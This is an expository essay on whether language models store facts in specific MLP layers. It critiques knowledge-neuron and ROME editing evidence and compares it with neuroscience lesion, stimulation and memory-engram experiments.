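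For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons shared by more than 70% of the wordings, and adjusted this threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. Because they chose that range, the small number of neurons is weak evidence of how concentrated facts are.

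The main test suppressed a fact's neurons by setting them to zero. This cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen only because they were highly active. But the score used to select the fact's neurons already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero, so a clear drop was almost guaranteed. A more independent check used sentences from the web. The neurons averaged an activation of 0.485 on text that mentioned both the subject and the object, and 0.019 on text that mentioned the subject alone.

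Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the old object's embedding from the neurons' outgoing weights and adding eight times the new object's embedding. The new object became the top answer in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited the same number of random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control because an inactive neuron adds nothing to the output, whatever its outgoing weights. Neurons as active as the chosen ones would have been a fairer comparison.

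### Two neurons for grammatical number

Dai and colleagues expected some high-scoring neurons to carry syntactic information, and they compared several wordings of each fact to filter these out. Niu and colleagues searched for these neurons using sentences from BLiMP, a collection of pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". For each of 283 determiner-noun combinations, they built 1,000 sentences and ran the neuron search on BERT.

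The method identified one neuron for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", but for none with "these" or "those". Both neurons are near the top of the network, where Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons.

Suppressing the plural neuron made "this" about four times as probable on average and "that" about three times, and cut the probabilities of "these" and "those" by more than half. It also lowered the probability of plural words the search had not used, such as "two" and "several". But it rarely changed which determiner BERT chose. BERT's accuracy at choosing the right determiner fell from 100% to 94.8% on the original pairs, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three harder versions of the test.

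The two results are compatible because BERT's preferences are strong before the edit. Going by the averages, the edit shifted the odds between "these" and "this" by a factor of about nine. If the odds were originally 100 to 1 in favour of "these", they would still be about 11 to 1 after the edit.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final output. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the neuron stores anything, because a model could store the same information in several places.

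They also compared how concentrated agreement and facts are. One of their measures normalises the neuron scores for each of $n$ prompts to length one, stacks them into a matrix, and takes its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The result is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. The table shows the range of results across types of determiner–noun agreement and across 34 factual relations.

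| Model | Agreement | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT and Llama 2, the scores for agreement fall within the range for facts, as Niu and colleagues say. In GPT-2, every type of agreement scores lower than every factual relation, so the claim that agreement and facts are equally localised holds less well for that model.

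The two-neuron result also depends on which word is missing. When BERT had to supply the noun instead of the determiner, Niu and colleagues listed 34 neurons for singular nouns and 27 for plural ones, and neither of the original two was among them. Both tasks involve the same grammatical rule, which suggests that the search finds neurons that help produce particular words at the blank. The model may represent the rule itself elsewhere.

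### What "scattered" shows

Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered". English doesn't require a plural noun after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is fine), but one usually follows. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, which they consider too shallow to count as knowledge of grammar.

The inference is weaker than it looks because BERT's task is to estimate how probable each word is, and "scattered" is less probable before a singular noun. Even a model that represents number perfectly should therefore lower the probability of "scattered" when something removes its evidence that the noun is plural. A fairly general signal for "more than one" would likely produce the effect on "two" and "several". A table of word pairs could produce the same effects, and these data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

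The experiment undermines the neuron search as evidence about facts in particular. The method adjusts its threshold until it returns a handful of neurons, and it also returned a handful for a rule of grammar. Facts could still be localised, since a model could store grammar and facts in a few neurons each.

### Capitals, toothache and verbs

Niu and colleagues tested ROME on questions beyond the usual paraphrases. They edited 568 facts about people's fields of work and checked whether the new answer carried over to the name of the occupation. For example, after changing Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, they prompted the model with "Anaxagoras is a famous" and checked whether "linguist" was more probable than "philosopher". They also edited 937 facts about capitals and tested the reversed statements. The table gives success rates in percent.

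| Edited statement | Test | GPT-2 XL: edit | GPT-2 XL: test | Llama 2 7B: edit | Llama 2 7B: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X works in the field of … | Occupation | 99.8 | 52.4 | 100 | 58.4 |
| X is the capital of … | Reversal | 96.4 | 23.7 | 100 | 33.4 |
| The capital of X is … | Reversal | 99.8 | 25.2 | 100 | 33.6 |

In their example of a reversal, they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model did so but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

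The score for reversed statements compares the probabilities of "Canada" and "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". But the edit changed only Canada's capital, which doesn't imply that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy, so "Italy" is still a correct answer. A fairer test would check whether "Canada" became more probable than it was before the edit.

It probably did not, because the reversed prompt doesn't contain the word "Canada" and so doesn't trigger the edit. The 24% to 34% of cases that count as successes may mostly be ones the unedited model already got wrong. Niu and colleagues don't report the unedited models' scores on this test, so we can't tell.

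In another example, they edited the answer to "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer". The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term. These phrases don't end in the same token as "toothache", so their keys differ from its key. If the edited layer looked up ailments by meaning, synonyms would probably have similar keys. The edit's failure to carry over to synonyms is evidence that the lookup at this layer depends on wording, though the model could still have separate entries there for "toothache" and "tooth pain".

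The prompt in the occupation test contains the subject's name, so it does trigger the edit. ROME set its value vector to make the model output one word, "linguistics", and the vector often failed to make "linguist" the more likely of the two occupations. Edits do sometimes carry over to a person's occupation. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as working with "a fellow physician".

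Niu and colleagues also applied ROME to grammar. They edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" when the subject was "the pilots". Niu and colleagues count this as a failure to change the rule. The same pattern would count as a success for a factual edit, because the edit carried over to a new context for the same subject and did not affect other subjects.

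This may be the paper's most useful result for judging the storage claim. By the usual standards of model editing, ROME made a specific edit that generalised. If a successful edit showed where a fact is stored, the layer must have stored an entry linking "authors" to "are". That is hard to believe, because the model gets agreement right for nouns in general. The edit more plausibly added an exception for one noun to a process that works for all of them.

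Causal tracing gave less clear results. When Niu and colleagues traced agreement in GPT-2 XL, they did not find the usual division between early MLPs and late attention. For subject–verb agreement, MLPs mattered most at layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at about layer 25. But this is weak evidence about where the model processes agreement, because restoring states changed the verb's probability by only a few millionths on average, compared with several percentage points in the original tracing of facts.

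### Facts that models learn in one direction

Unedited models also fail on reversed statements. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. Given a description that had come before the name in training, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was at most 0.1%, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

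The effect also seems to occur with real facts. GPT-4, released in 2023, could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because so many facts are rare. Adding reversed text to the training data reduces the problem.

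A model may have learned that the capital of Canada is Ottawa without learning the reverse, or it may have learned the two separately. In either case, even an edit that replaced exactly what training had stored for one direction would fail the reversal test, so failing it doesn't show that the edit was in the wrong place.

An edit that works in only one direction isn't evidence that it was made in the right place either. Berglund and colleagues cite ROME's one-way edits as evidence that models may store the two directions differently, but an edit tied to one key would work in only one direction whether or not they do. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction for diffusion language models, whose attention runs in both directions. Such a model can have the reverse association available even though an update fitted to one key isn't triggered by the reversed question. To fix this, they fit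 keys from both sides of the statement.

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that models edited with most methods do badly when tested on the new fact in reverse, while putting the fact in the prompt helps somewhat. Berglund and colleagues likewise found that models can reverse a statement in the prompt. Models have difficulty reversing facts that training or editing has put into the weights.

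Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 small transformers on text about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who the mothers and fathers were, but a model could work this out from the other relations. All the models memorised the training text. Some also got nearly all the missing facts right, but only when training included a strong enough penalty on large weights.

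Kim and colleagues then compared a model that had inferred the missing facts with one that hadn't. In the successful model, they could represent each relation $r$ by a matrix $M_r$ that scores pairs of people:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^T M_r\, o$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the model's internal vectors for the two people. Swapping the people and transposing the matrix leaves the score unchanged, so the transposed matrix for "husband" also works for "wife". In the middle layers, this scoring picked the right person over 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. Edits to this model carried over to reversed and related facts, but edits to the other model did not, even when the edit itself worked.

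Whether an edit passes a reversal test therefore depends partly on how the model learned its facts. The models here were small and trained on a few kinds of family relation, so the result shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it accounts for GPT-2 XL.

### Token patterns and knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns make certain words more or less likely in certain contexts. People can often interpret the patterns in linguistic terms, but the patterns don't match grammatical or factual categories. They argue that knowledge should survive logically equivalent changes, such as swapping in a synonym or reversing an identity.

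How much this matters depends on what one means by knowledge. By a strict version of their standard, people would often fail too. Someone can know that dentists treat toothache and have no idea what odontalgia is. Most people recite the alphabet more easily forwards than backwards, but we usually still say they know it. Berglund and colleagues point to similar effects in studies of human memory, though they know of none as stark as a drop to zero. One could reasonably say that the models have a limited kind of knowledge or that they have none, and experiments on neurons won't settle which description to use.

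The storage claim is true of an MLP layer if the layer contains a pattern that makes "Ottawa" likely after "The capital of Canada is" and the model relies on that pattern, whether or not the pattern deserves to be called knowledge. Niu and colleagues' conclusion is mainly about what the MLPs store, and they accept that the MLPs store something.

### Neurons that change with the question

Later work on knowledge neurons more directly challenges the idea that a fact is stored in a fixed place. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons separately for each wording of a fact and measured the share of neurons found for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if that share fell below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, the same 77% of facts were inconsistent under three different attribution methods. The figure was 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in Llama 2 7B.

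The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlaps average only 16% to 25% even for facts above it. Similarly, when Niu and colleagues used the original requirement that 70% of wordings share a neuron, their search found fewer than one neuron on average for 12 of the 34 factual relations in Llama 2 7B.

Chen and colleagues then set the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, this erasure scored 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on ordinary text.

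They also found that weakening the strongest attention scores made the neurons for the current wording less active and had little effect on other neurons. They infer that the neurons are associated with the question more than with the fact, and that attention selects which of them become active.

This is a serious problem for Dai and colleagues' version of the thesis, which assumed that different wordings of a fact share its true knowledge neurons. They looked at neurons at the position where the model predicts the answer, where the wording of the question can already have affected them. The problem matters less for ROME's version, because ROME edits at the last token of the subject, which often comes before the words that ask the question.

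A fact could also have several sets of neurons that each do the same job. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) called these "degenerate knowledge neurons", after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by the strength of their connections and suppressed the groups one by one. The probability of the answer generally fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained, and by about 40% to 60% once all were suppressed.

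Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers selected groups of neurons, since they kept only those that could support the answer alone. But if such groups are common, a small effect from suppressing one, such as the few determiners that flipped in BERT, could mean that other neurons took over. In that case, the fact would not be stored in a single place that an edit could reveal.

### Units shared across kinds of agreement

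Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, including GPT-2 XL. For each phenomenon, they picked the 1% of residual-stream entries whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they repeated the selection on separate halves of the sentences, the resulting sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

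Setting the selected entries to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random entries. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3. So the models depend on these entries to some extent, but keep most of their accuracy without them.

Different kinds of agreement shared many entries. The largest overlap, 86%, was between two tests of determiner–noun agreement, one that changes the noun and one that changes the determiner. Niu and colleagues' lists of BERT neurons for the same two tests had no neurons in common. The studies used different models and looked at different components, but the contrast fits the suspicion that the neuron search finds the last steps in producing a word and misses what the two tests share.

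Residual-stream entries are activations, so this doesn't show which weights store the rule. But it suggests that GPT-2 XL handles agreement through components shared by many nouns. ROME could still change the verb for "authors" without changing it for "pilots". An edit can therefore behave like a change to one stored entry even when the model seems to produce the original answer in a more general way.

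## Lesions and stimulation in the brain

Neuroscientists were intervening in brains to locate skills and memories long before anyone edited a language model, and they faced the same difficulty. They mostly use lesions, which destroy or silence part of the brain, and stimulation, which makes cells in part of it fire. If an animal loses an ability after a lesion, they usually infer that the ability depends on the damaged part. If stimulation produces a behaviour, they usually infer that activity in the stimulated part is enough to produce it, at least while the rest of the brain works normally.

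Necessity and sufficiency are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion and inactivation techniques in animals, gives eye movements as an example. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each have their own connection to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. Stimulating either area makes the eyes jump. An animal that permanently loses one area has only temporary trouble with these movements, while an animal that loses both has a lasting deficit. Activity in either area is therefore sufficient to produce the movements, but neither area is necessary.

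A ROME edit is more like stimulation than like a lesion, so it bears on sufficiency and not on necessity.

### What a lesion can show

A lesion might make an animal worse at everything, so researchers also test abilities they expect the lesion to spare. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, did this with lesions of the middle temporal area (MT), part of the monkey's visual cortex, where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. The monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights. A monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

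An injection of a nerve poison destroyed a small part of MT on one side. The next day, the monkey's threshold for dots in the opposite half of the visual field was three to eight times as high as before. The threshold in the other half did not change, and the monkey could judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before.

When a lesion impairs one task and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. One weakness is that the first task may just be more sensitive to damage of any kind. A double dissociation adds a lesion elsewhere that impairs the second task and spares the first. A difference in general sensitivity can't explain both results.

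Even a double dissociation doesn't show where a brain holds information. Cutting the left optic nerve blinds only the left eye, and cutting the right nerve blinds only the right eye, but the nerves carry information without storing it. Newsome and colleagues raised a similar possibility about their own lesions, that MT might only supply a steady, unspecific drive to another area that holds the signals about direction.

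In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Of these removals, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped one or two.

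Some transistors therefore seemed necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. The finding is even more misleading as evidence about storage. The games differ in their programs, which the console reads from cartridges, so the "Donkey Kong transistors" are in a component that doesn't store the game.

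Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the processor differs from a brain in relevant ways, such as being unable to shift functions away from damaged areas. They also think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game. Factual prompts have a similar problem. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a model must recognise a name, interpret a question and produce a word, as well as recall a fact. Deleting a component that any of these steps needs could stop the model from answering "Paris".

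### A skill that survived the loss of a brain region

A lesion can also impair a skill by disturbing a different region that actually controls the skill. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat learned its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after permanently losing their motor cortex.

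When Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a small part of the motor cortex with a drug in five trained rats, performance dropped sharply and the paw movements became disordered. One of these rats later had its motor cortex destroyed. Ten days after the lesion it performed as it had before, even though the lowest dose of the drug had been enough to disrupt its skill. In five other rats, using light to make cells in the motor cortex fire also disrupted the skill, though the same light did not visibly move a resting animal.

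The drug experiment alone could have led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the motor cortex stored the skill. To find out what had happened instead, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, whose song circuits researchers know better. In these birds, a region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. Silencing Nif in five birds reduced their songs to something like the babbling of young finches. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif didn't sing for two days and then sang nearly normally, so practice can't explain their recovery.

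Recordings from HVC pointed to a cause. Activity there fell immediately after a lesion to Nif, and its pattern during singing changed, but both recovered over the next few days. In a computer simulation, cells that adjusted their own excitability after losing their usual input produced a similar recovery, although Otchy and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms.

They propose calling a region "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that a behaviour needs and that is not available elsewhere. A region is "permissive" if the behaviour needs its activity in the short term but the region supplies no essential information. By this definition, Nif is permissive for a song the bird has already learned. They write that its capacity to influence the song "is not exercised under normal conditions". In this respect, Nif is much like a dormant pathway in a language model.

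Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent interventions had different effects. He said that the brain works on several timescales and that any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture, according to *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015). *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022), a review of work on the auditory cortex, warns that silencing tissue beyond the target can exaggerate a region's role, while leaving part of the target active can hide it.

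A language model with fixed weights cannot recover over several days, so ablating one of its components is more like the drug injection than the permanent lesion, although other components can sometimes compensate within a single run. Setting an MLP's output to zero removes a signal that later layers received throughout training, and the model might stop answering "Paris" for that reason alone. Deleting the component and then training the model further on text that contains nothing about the Eiffel Tower would be closer to the permanent lesion. If the model then answered "Paris" again, the deleted weights could not have been the only ones that held the fact.

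### Stimulation and the neurons' own tuning

The lesions did not show whether MT supplies information about direction, so Newsome and colleagues tested this by recording from its neurons and stimulating them. They first recorded from 60 neurons while two monkeys judged the direction of the moving dots. For each neuron, they calculated how well an observer could judge the direction by comparing its firing with that of an imaginary neuron with the opposite preferred direction. For 76% of the neurons, the resulting threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's own, so the signals in MT were good enough to support the monkeys' judgements.

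Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction, which made it practical to stimulate the area to change those judgements. At each of 62 sites in three monkeys, Newsome and colleagues first measured which direction the local neurons preferred. They then passed a weak current through the electrode on a random half of the trials. If the monkeys relied on these neurons, the current should have made them report the preferred direction more often.

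The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted the judgements in the predicted direction. In one experiment, the shift was as large as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved in the preferred direction, and in another it was equivalent to 20.1%. If each significant shift had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 out of 30 going in the predicted direction would have been

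$$\frac{30 + 1}{2^{30}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 1 in 35 million.

This evidence is persuasive because Newsome and colleagues based their prediction on the neurons' tuning, which they had measured before stimulating anything. The current had the same settings at every site and carried no information about direction. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect was weak or absent when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons responded to. The current probably did not drive the eye movements directly, because the positions of the two lights varied from site to site and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion.

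Tuning alone would have been weaker evidence. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity strongly tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the transistors had no direct role in setting it. If the only evidence had come from stimulation, it would have shown just that MT could affect the monkeys' choices. The two results together are much harder to explain unless the brain uses activity in MT as a signal about direction.

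Even this does not show that MT is the only source of the signal. When Newsome and colleagues destroyed all of MT on one side in another monkey, its thresholds never returned to normal, but the lasting deficit was smaller than in the first week. They attribute part of the recovery to pathways outside MT and describe MT as one stage in a longer pathway.

ROME has no equivalent of the prediction from tuning, because the researcher's target determines the direction of the change, and the layer's response to the Eiffel Tower before the edit doesn't predict it.

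### Reactivating a memory

Experiments on memory traces, or engrams, are closer to fact editing because they involve something an animal has learned. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) labelled the cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. They later reactivated those cells with light.

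The mice carried a genetic switch that made recently active cells produce a light-sensitive channel, so that blue light could later make those cells fire. The drug doxycycline, given in their food, kept the switch off. Liu and colleagues let the mice get used to chamber A, stopped the drug for two days, and then gave the mice foot shocks in chamber B. They then resumed the drug and returned the mice to chamber A, where the mice had never been shocked.

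Mice freeze when they are afraid. In chamber A, the mice froze much more when the light was on than when it was off. The amount of freezing depended on the labelling:

| Version of the experiment | Mice | Time spent freezing with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Two days without the drug, one side of the brain | 12 | about 15% |
| One day without the drug, one side | 5 | about 25% |
| Both sides of the brain | 6 | about 35% |

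For comparison, Liu and colleagues say that about 60% is typical for mice that return to the chamber where they received shocks. They suggest that the shorter period without the drug worked better because it labelled fewer cells unrelated to the shock.

Light did not increase freezing in control mice that received no shocks, or in those whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive channel. It also had no significant effect when the cells had been labelled in a third chamber and the mice received their shocks in chamber B. So the freezing depended on which cells fired and on what had happened to the mouse while those cells were active.

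These cells may not have stored the link between the chamber and the shock. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (2013) points out that they could have activated cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, that held the link. Liu and colleagues favour a similar account, in which the hippocampus represents the chamber and the amygdala combines this with the shock. In that case, the labelled cells act more like ROME's key than a complete key–value pair, because they identify the chamber and something later in the pathway produces the fear.

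They also caution that the labelled cells may not be necessary for recall, even though they are sufficient for it. Other parts of the hippocampus may hold similar traces and reach the amygdala by other routes. In an earlier study, mutant mice could form and recall fear memories without the dentate gyrus's normal input to the next hippocampal region. But the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) cites an experiment in which silencing labelled dentate gyrus cells during recall reduced the fear response. As in the rats and finches, only the sudden loss did harm, but the mutant mice also learned under different conditions and may have stored the memory differently.

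### Creating a false memory

Ramirez and colleagues then used the labelling method to create a false memory in mice, in a 2013 paper that Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* reprints with annotations. They labelled the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice explored chamber A. The next day, they gave the mice foot shocks in chamber B while using light to reactivate those cells. The mice later froze in chamber A, where they had never received a shock, but not in a new chamber C. Eight mice had the light-sensitive channel, and six control mice without it showed no such effect.

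In another version, the mice visited chamber C before receiving the shocks. Chamber A was still the only one where they froze more than the controls. The false memory also affected which chamber mice chose when given two: eight mice avoided the one whose cells Ramirez and colleagues had reactivated during the shocks, while the controls had no preference. A side effect of the reactivation was that mice froze less than controls in chamber B, where the shocks had really happened.

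The results resemble those of a good edit. The new association affects avoidance as well as freezing, much as an edit carries over to a paraphrase. Fear of chamber A does not spread to chamber C, much as an edit does not change the model's answer that the Louvre is in Paris. But Ramirez and colleagues controlled only which cells fired during the shocks. The mouse's own learning process determined which synapses changed, whereas in ROME the researcher chooses where to write the new association.

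The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that memories in CA1 may depend more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active, so the failure may not mean that CA1 lacks a usable trace of the chamber. The sets of cells activated by two different chambers also overlapped by 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus.

Later work gives another reason to interpret the failure cautiously. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) reports that 20 light pulses per second worked for the dentate gyrus, but that labelled cells in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex responded better to four. The study therefore tested each candidate region at several frequencies. Wang and Veitch found the same problem with a fixed steering recipe for attention heads.

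### Four criteria for a memory mechanism

Martin, Grimwood and Morris (2000) set out four criteria in *Synaptic plasticity and memory* for judging whether changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, store memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) explains them. Each criterion has a fairly direct equivalent for the claim that layer $L$ of a language model stores a fact.

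| Criterion | In an animal | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Learning measurably changes the strength of synapses | Learning the fact measurably changes the weights of layer $L$ |
| Mimicry | Making the same changes in an animal without the experience creates the memory | Making the same changes in a model that never learned the fact makes it state the fact |
| Anterograde alteration | Preventing the changes prevents learning | Freezing layer $L$ during training prevents the model from learning the fact |
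| Retrograde alteration | Interfering with the changes after learning erases the memory | Undoing the changes to layer $L$ removes the fact |

A successful edit resembles mimicry, one of the four criteria, but doesn't fully meet even that one. Mimicry requires the same changes that learning would have made, but ROME's update doesn't use any information about how training changed the weights. A stricter test would train one copy of a model on a new fact, then add only the resulting change in layer $L$ to a copy that had not learned the fact.

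Mimicry is also weaker evidence in a language model because it is much easier there. In neuroscience, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* finds that most support for the synaptic theory comes from experiments that block learning, and that there is very little evidence that mimicry is possible. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) describes an artificial memory that researchers created entirely by stimulation, pairing activity in smell circuits with activity in inputs that signal reward or aversion. But that experiment controlled groups of neurons, and the next challenge is to control individual synapses. Creating a memory that way would be strong evidence for the synaptic theory, because a random set of synaptic changes would be very unlikely to produce a particular memory. By contrast, ROME can make a language model give a particular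 answer at most of the layers where researchers have tried it.

The other three criteria are informative only if researchers apply them carefully. Detectability is almost always met because ordinary training changes nearly every weight at every step, so researchers would need to find a change specific to the fact. Anterograde alteration may be too strict. Lee and colleagues' models learned new facts in a randomly chosen tenth of the MLP neurons, so a model with one frozen layer would probably learn the fact in the others. That would not show where the model stores the fact when every layer can change.

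Retrograde alteration comes closest to testing the storage claim, but it has to undo the changes that training made. Unlearning is a different intervention, and Lee and colleagues found that it works about as well on the wrong weights. Even undoing the real changes would not solve the optic nerve problem, because layer $L$ might have learned to pass the fact on without storing it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

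Language models are much easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can read every weight, copy the model, damage exactly the part they choose, and restore it exactly afterward, so the same model can serve as its own control any number of times. Otchy and colleagues had to estimate how far their drug spread, and when they recorded from HVC, they had destroyed more than 80% of Nif in only 4 of 11 birds.

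Researchers can also test every location in a model, as Datta and colleagues did when they edited each fact at every layer. Neuroscientists usually have to choose a few sites in advance. Testing every layer can show whether a suspected layer stands out, but not what an effect means. Jonas and Kording removed every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and still got a misleading answer.

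Weight editing relies more on optimisation than brain stimulation does, which weakens it as evidence. Newsome and colleagues did not adjust their current to produce a particular judgement, and it had no significant effect at 32 of the 62 sites. Neuroscientists tune stimulation to some extent, for instance by trying several frequencies, but in GPT-2 XL, ROME's search adjusts 1,600 numbers at once to produce one chosen answer. Giving a layer the activation it naturally has for another subject, such as the Colosseum, is closer to stimulating the brain with an electrode. When Makelov and colleagues tried this, it had almost no effect.

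## Tests that give stronger evidence of storage

ROME edits succeed at most layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. The result of a better test depends on the fact's location, so the test can fail when a researcher picks the wrong one.

### Removing what a layer contributes

If layer 18 holds the Eiffel Tower's location, the model should stop answering "Paris" once the layer's contribution is gone. Deleting the whole layer would also damage thousands of other answers. ROME's own algebra offers something finer, because setting the target vector to zero gives

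$$W' = W - \frac{Wk_*\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edited matrix returns zero for the Eiffel Tower's key and nearly its old output for most other keys. The edit involves no search for a helpful vector, so it can't work by writing a strong new signal. A zero output might disrupt later layers, so it is safer to use the layer's average output across many landmarks instead.

If the model stops answering "Paris" when the Eiffel Tower's location is removed from a layer's output, the layer was contributing to the answer, but it may only have helped the model recognise the name. It is also hard to remove the location without removing much else, because the layer writes one vector at the token "Tower" that may carry many of the tower's properties.

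Damage to other facts is also an ambiguous sign. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately lost less of their other knowledge. An ablation that harms neighbouring facts may therefore still target the right place, if the model stores those facts in shared parts.

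The results of removal tests also depend on which units are removed. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared knowledge neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Gemma-2 2B, removing the most active features of the residual stream cut the probability of the right answer by about 85%, while removing knowledge neurons cut it by 45%. The weak effects of removing neurons may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of unit. But the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers, so the 85% drop is little evidence about which weights supplied the fact. Removing features of the MLP activations, which is a more direct test of the storage claim, cut the probability by 73%.

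### Self-repair

Removing one MLP's output usually has little effect on a factual answer. Either the layer contributes little or other layers make up for the loss, and a plain ablation doesn't show which.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the second possibility in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the last word of each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the top word's score through the residual stream. The total effect is how far that score falls after the replacement, including the effect of any changes it causes in the rest of the network.

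For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose an input they may rely on. When one attention layer was removed, a later one often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose a layer adds 4 units to the score for "Paris" and later layers give back 70% of that when it disappears. The ablation then shows a drop of

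$$4 - 0.7 \times 4 = 1.2$$

and a researcher who reads this as the layer's contribution underestimates it by a factor of more than three. Some signal does survive, since the compensation was incomplete on average.

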